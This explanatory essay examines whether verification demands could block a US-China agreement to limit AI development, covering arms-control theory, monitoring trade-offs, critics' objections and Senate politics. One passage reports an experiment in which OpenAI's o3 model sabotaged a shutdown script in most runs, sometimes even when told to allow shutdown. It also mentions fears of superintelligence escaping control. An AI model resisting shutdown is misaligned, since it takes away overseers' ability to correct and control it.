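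Some people also expect that a country with even a short lead in AI could make it permanent. Parshall uses the same arithmetic as Iklé's problem of deterring a cheat, where a bigger gain from cheating requires a higher chance of detection. If the gain is 99 times the penalty, the chance must exceed 99 percent. Someone who believes the winner of the AI race will dominate the world can therefore sincerely demand near-certain detection. Parshall concludes that the detection goal is "largely a political decision", because it depends on how the potential cheat sees the gain and the penalty, which no sensor can measure.

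Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reach a similar result with a formal model of two rival states. The faster a state could build a forbidden weapon, and the more it would gain from having it, the more closely the other has to watch it. A limit of zero nuclear weapons would need stricter monitoring than a limit of 100, because one hidden bomb would change the balance more. But their model implies that monitoring never has to be perfect if it reveals nothing else of military value. Both states save the cost of an arms race by keeping the agreement, so each has something to lose if caught.

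The argument holds even when cheating would be quick and the response slow. Without an agreement, the rival could build the weapon just as quickly, and the other state would respond just as slowly. An agreement with good enough monitoring makes neither side weaker.

This defense applies especially well to Daley's example, because the agreement limits secrecy rather than training. If China secretly broke it, the United States would miss a warning that it wouldn't have had without the agreement anyway. It would also have revealed its own training runs, which is a real disadvantage, but it would not have held back its AI development. A treaty that capped training would leave the complying country further behind if the other side cheated, so critics of that treaty could reasonably demand stricter verification.

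Daley admits that his example depends on neither country expecting a short lead to become permanent. A country that expected to win that way would have little reason to warn its rival. An American who opposed the agreement on those grounds might be sincere, but better monitoring wouldn't change his mind.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle to arms control is that the access needed to reveal cheating also reveals other secrets. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

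Suppose access could be scored from 0 (none) to 100 (complete), and that the United States needs at least 40 to be confident that China is declaring its runs, while China can safely allow up to 50. Any arrangement between 40 and 50 would work. If China could safely allow only 30, no arrangement would work, even if both governments sincerely wanted a treaty and neither planned to cheat.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. By 1996, it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow him. The obstruction then looked like evidence of hidden weapons and contributed to the 2003 war.

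Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which their spies could count, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections.

Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic fights over arms control are bitter only because this trade-off is usually severe, which leads each government to refuse the access that would satisfy the other's hawks. If they are right, many demands that look like blocking tactics are sincere requests that the other side can't safely grant. That explanation fits the American retreat from "anytime, anywhere" missile inspections in 1987, when US agencies realized what Soviet inspectors might see. It doesn't account for Barry Goldwater's opposition to SALT II, which he planned to vote against even after deciding it was verifiable.

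In their account, the trade-off is worse when the forbidden activity resembles permitted ones and takes place near other secrets. Both are true of AI training. Daley places large clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and identify, and biological weapons, which are hard to tell from ordinary industry. A cluster is a big installation, but the same chips may also serve companies, spies and the armed forces. Records of its use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

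The choice of inspector could help a little. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a country with its own leading AI laboratories might use inspections to spy on rivals. It suggests Australia, which has none, could contribute inspectors and test equipment in working data centers. But it concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

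Daley accepts that better technology can ease the trade-off by letting inspectors learn more from less access, but argues that the same AI tools that detect an undeclared run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. Chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing is, and a series of routine reports might reveal a laboratory's schedule. Governments can also keep the data and analyze it years later with better tools.

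In the scoring example, better analysis might reduce the access that the United States needs from 40 to 30 but also reduce the access that China can safely allow from 50 to 25. An agreement that was possible before would then be impossible, because the United States would need more access than China could allow.

Daley thinks the political argument over standards then makes matters worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more uncertainty about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the fear of spying. Advances in AI speed up each step. He expects some of the resulting objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

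This argument is plausible, but Daley doesn't show how often the harm would outweigh the benefit. That probably depends on the method. A power meter reveals much less than a copy of all the data passing between chips, though a rival could combine the meter's readings with other intelligence. Better analysis also helps with satellite images, which a country can take without the other's agreement.

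Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals what is needed to verify the treaty and as little else as possible. The inspected country could also check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability". The Chemical Weapons Convention does something similar by letting a host cover equipment and remove papers before an inspection. Daley says researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six limited tasks, but that it is conjecture whether this would work against a state.

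He also wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. They would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the margins of error. Anyone who then demanded more access would have to point to tested evidence. This would make it harder to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement came close, and would give honest critics a way to prove their point.

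Daley cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. He thinks AI is changing too quickly for that pace and wants short rounds of testing that the countries can revise. Even after two decades of shared technical work, the test ban did not get the 67 votes it needed in the US Senate.

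## Are opponents of AI limits using the argument now?

No treaty limiting AI development is before the US Senate in December 2026, so no senator has had to explain a vote on one. But Americans have been arguing since the summer about slowing AI down, and several opponents of limits have publicly given their reasons, few of which concern verification.

### From the July letter to the Shenzhen summit

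On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, they asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. A treaty would need many of the same tools to check compliance.

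Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more direct appeal in September. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for American legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to *AI* (Parekh,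 2026). The proposals would bind American companies but not China.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI, although President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

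Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

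One guardrail is the view, shared by the United States and China, that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work. It would be very hard to verify, because whether a person or a program makes a decision depends on software and procedures that satellites cannot detect. But politicians seldom ask for proof that a promise is being kept when it requires little of their own side. Trump accepted this one, much as the Senate in 2003 accepted the Moscow Treaty, which had no monitoring provisions.

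### "Almost impossible" to verify

The fullest verification argument against an AI treaty is Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, which also published Koch and colleagues' study of treaty violations. Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control works by "count-and-cap", in which a treaty sets a limit and inspectors check the count against it. They think applying this to AI is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They write that the competition depends on computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electricity, and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings".

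According to a note at the end of the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing these claims. The ideas came from a conversation it had with one of the authors, and both authors edited the text. But they published it under their own names, and in a later section they repeat that proprietary models "make effective verification impossible".

Inspectors can't tell from a model what its owner will do with it, but most proposals for limiting AI don't require them to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs and verify the limit by tracking AI chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, though imperfectly. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is stronger for talent and model weights, since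 engineers can work anywhere and anyone who has the weights can copy them.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on keeping track of chips. They want strict export controls to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced hardware, access to it through cloud services, and even "the chips already in the wild". They admit that present controls leak. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly hiding the real destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg treat these leaks as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but also as a reason to police export controls harder. A government that could police the controls well could track many of the chips that a treaty would cover.

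They could answer that leaks matter less for export controls, because stopping most chips still slows China down without restricting American developers, while a treaty that catches most cheating would restrict the United States too. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns what each country gives up, and it would still apply if verification were very good.

### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg's second objection is that China wants AI arms control "because Beijing intends to cheat". They write that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not obey it. Their evidence about China is mostly its record on trade agreements, and they compare China with Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union.

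A poor record is a good reason to want strong monitoring, but it doesn't show what a government intends to do about an agreement that nobody has written. The paper also gives another reason for Beijing's interest: China is behind in AI models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down. If so, it has some reason to keep a treaty as well as to break one, because it could catch up to a cap while the leader was held there.

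Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also starts from the premise that China is in second place but reaches the opposite policy. He thinks Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it there permanently, so Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Both articles rely on American control of things China needs. Salib would use that control to bargain, while Dodge and Hochberg would use it to stay ahead. The same restrictions can't fully serve both purposes, because a threat only helps in a negotiation if the other side can avoid it by agreeing. The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen summit, which would fit either plan.

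### Objections that monitoring would not meet

Dodge and Hochberg also oppose limits that both countries would obey, an objection that perfect verification wouldn't resolve. They write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI "is a better one", and that "going as quickly as possible" is the only plausible way for the United States to keep its military advantage.

Opponents of AI limits borrow a more general argument from the strategist Colin Gray, whose book *House of Cards* held that meaningful arms control between adversaries is politically impossible. By this reasoning, any treaty China signs must not restrain it much. No Chinese concession could then count as evidence that a meaningful agreement is possible, which makes the argument as hard to refute as Amrom Katz's remark about never having found anything successfully hidden.

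Their article also contains one strong argument for limits. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that it is "incredibly important" to control the spread of such systems, but they don't explain how building them as quickly as possible would make them safer.

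David Sacks objects on different grounds. Until March he was President Trump's adviser on AI, and he now heads a council that advises the president on science. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his answer to Amodei's September essay. He said the companies were free to slow down by themselves, since they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, under which people can sue over harm a product causes. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

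Better monitoring would not address regulatory capture. Sacks came closest to a verification argument when he questioned the independence of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. That objection applies to one inspector, and a government could meet it by choosing another. His voluntary slowdown would still raise the verification problem, since each company would want to know that the others had slowed down too.

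Karpf shares some of Sacks's suspicion but wants more regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and asks why the industry should police itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Vice President JD Vance has said that AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them", according to a TechRadar headline. In a speech at a Paris summit in February 2025, quoted by Dodge and Hochberg, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety.

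| Who objects | Objection | Would better verification answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Nobody can verify limits on AI | Yes, if it worked |
| Dodge and Hochberg | China would cheat | Partly, if the United States would also respond |
| Dodge and Hochberg | The United States should stay ahead | No |
| Sacks | The companies would write rules that suit them | No |
| Trump | Regulation could hamper innovation | No |
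| Karpf | The industry should not set its own pace | No |

Nothing here shows that anyone is using verification as a blocking tactic. Dodge and Hochberg ask for something close to impossible, since they name no level of monitoring that would satisfy them. But they state their other objections on the same pages, much as Charles Kupperman did when he wrote that a bad agreement stays bad however verifiable it is. The reported objections of Sacks and Trump don't depend on verification, so neither has needed to name a standard for it.

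Opponents of AI limits have little need for a pretext now. The president says that regulation could hold back innovation, and people who agree with him can say so openly. A pretext becomes more useful when limits are popular and a real agreement is close.

### Would an agreement need 67 votes?

An AI agreement might not go to the Senate as a treaty. In 1972, Congress approved the first SALT agreement's limits on offensive missiles by joint resolution, which requires a majority in each house. A 1961 law bars the government from agreeing to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. Nobody has established whether a training run, or a data center that mostly serves businesses, would count as an armament.

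A president can also act alone, as Barack Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. That avoids a vote but gives the other country a weaker promise, because the next president can withdraw. Trump did so in 2018. Agreements such as the incident channel probably need no vote.

Daley expects that limits on private companies would need national laws requiring laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records for the monitors. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could block such a law, while 34 could block a treaty. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump could still veto the law.

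The best reason to doubt that impossible demands would defeat an agreement is that a president who wanted one could start with steps that no group of senators could block. But the most important agreements are the least protected from such demands. A binding cap on AI training would very likely need the Senate's approval in some form, and any senator could then ask for proof that China had no hidden data center.

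The demand would be effective because the doubts behind it are real. Nobody can rule out a hidden site, and Daley thinks the advantage lies with whoever can present "every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable". David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools aren't ready. He expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would have to switch data centers off and check on them with inspectors and satellites.

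It is fairly easy to check that a large data center is switched off, but much harder to check that it is answering customers' questions and not training a new model. The strictest senators might therefore accept only the most drastic treaty, one that shuts large data centers down, and that would lose the votes of senators who want the economic benefits of AI. A demand for near-certainty could split the treaty's supporters this way even if everyone making it was sincere.

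In an early October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Majorities in both parties chose "too fast". This would make it politically risky for a senator to defend racing ahead, but it might also encourage him to say that he favors limits and objects only to the verification. A general wish for slower AI also isn't support for a particular treaty, and the Senate voted down the nuclear test ban in 1999 even though it was popular.

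Leaders of the American weapons laboratories argued against a nuclear test ban for decades, and their doubts about monitoring were influential. By contrast, the heads of several leading AI companies have asked for a slower pace of development, and many of their employees have asked for monitoring tools. Their testimony could be powerful support for an agreement, unless senators decide that Sacks and Karpf are right about the companies' interests.

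### Planning for the worst case

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon offer advice from nuclear policy to people working on AI verification. They expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were with nuclear weapons. They also argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never really stopped shaping American plans. A planner who assumes that the other side will hide everything it can, and do so perfectly, will never find monitoring good enough.

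Panda and McKeon acknowledge that this advice is hard to follow, because the more damage a technology could do, the less a government can ignore the worst cases. In AI, people fear that superintelligence will escape human control and that an adversary will cross an important threshold first.

There is a good reply to their advice. People who want to slow AI down usually say that it could be extraordinarily dangerous, so they can't easily tell a skeptic that one secret training run would be too small to matter. Daley also accepts that a large enough lead might be decisive and lasting. In that case, there would be no equivalent of the nuclear balance, where both sides knew they could destroy each other, to make restraint attractive, so the worst case deserves real weight.

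Detection can be good enough without being certain, because the worst case can also happen without an agreement. Suppose China has a 30 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead if it and the United States race. Suppose also that under a treaty that caps training, China can gain that lead only by cheating without being caught in time, and that this would be twice as harmful because the United States had held back. The treaty is then safer as long as the chance of successful cheating is below 15 percent. The table gives the detection rate this requires.

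| Chance that China tries to cheat | Chance of timely detection needed for the treaty to be safer |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 85% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 15% or less | None |

The figures are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Even someone certain that China will cheat should accept a treaty if the chance of detection is above 85 percent. Making the decisive lead ten times as harmful doesn't change the table, because the harm would grow equally without the treaty. A more valuable lead could make China more likely to cheat, but the top row already assumes that it will.

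Confidence about winning the race does raise the requirement. Someone who agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that export controls can keep the United States ahead might put China's chance of winning at 5 percent instead of 30. If he is also sure that China will cheat, he needs the chance of detection to be above 97.5 percent. He could sincerely demand a standard that monitors are unlikely to meet, and changing his mind would mean arguing about export controls, not power meters. The example also leaves out the danger that hurried developers in either country lose control of what they build, which is Amodei's greatest worry and the main concern of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Counting that danger would lower every figure in the table.

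### Fixing the standard in advance

Supporters of an agreement can try to settle what counts as good enough verification before anyone knows who would gain from changing the standard. Daley wants the two governments to define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. The consequences could start with extra inspections and escalate to suspending access to each other's markets. The governments would also need to agree on the size of training run that monitors must catch and on a rule for adding up a run split among several sites.

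The International Atomic Energy Agency already works with numbers like these. Its inspectors check that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, which Panda and McKeon point out is a different job from arms control inspection. But the agency has had to define how much missing material matters. It counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a first bomb might need, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. Critics have long argued that this threshold is too high, but disputing a published figure is more useful than arguing about whether verification is "effective".

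A standard agreed by negotiators doesn't bind the senators who vote later, or the next president. Within a few years of SALT II, the Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. AI also changes faster than missiles did, so a government might have an honest reason to renegotiate the numbers every year, but anyone who wanted to escape the limits could give the same reason. Agreeing on a standard has worked best when an opponent proposed it himself. Reagan's officials had asked for on-site measurement of Soviet nuclear tests, and once Moscow agreed, it was hard for anyone to ask for more.

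The joint technical trials that Daley recommends could establish which numbers are realistic. He thinks they could begin before a treaty, through unofficial or parallel national exercises. A report on how to catch cheats could also help people cheat, so some results would have to stay secret, and outsiders would have to take them on trust. Trials don't always settle arguments. After the joint nuclear test measurement in 1988, each government used the results to support its own method.

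If the results are secret, someone credible has to vouch for them. Daley suggests a panel with security clearances, or one that both countries trust. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and margins of error. He admits that this will fail if the governments don't trust the panel. Finding members could be difficult, because many of the people who understand the largest AI systems work for the companies that build them, and Sacks has already questioned METR. Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, but the Reagan administration dismissed their 1988 study of Soviet tests, and Congress closed the office in 1995.

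The governments could also start with a small step, such as Daley's agreement to declare large training runs without limiting them. This requires much less trust than a cap, but the leading country would gain least from it because secrecy helps the leader most. A step can also be too small to help with verification. The September incident channel, for example, may help in a crisis, but discussing incidents won't teach anyone how to count chips.

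LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside American laboratories would be a domestic step, and it might show how much an inspector needs to see. It would leave the hardest part of a treaty for later, because a company that admits an American evaluator has not agreed to admit a Chinese one.
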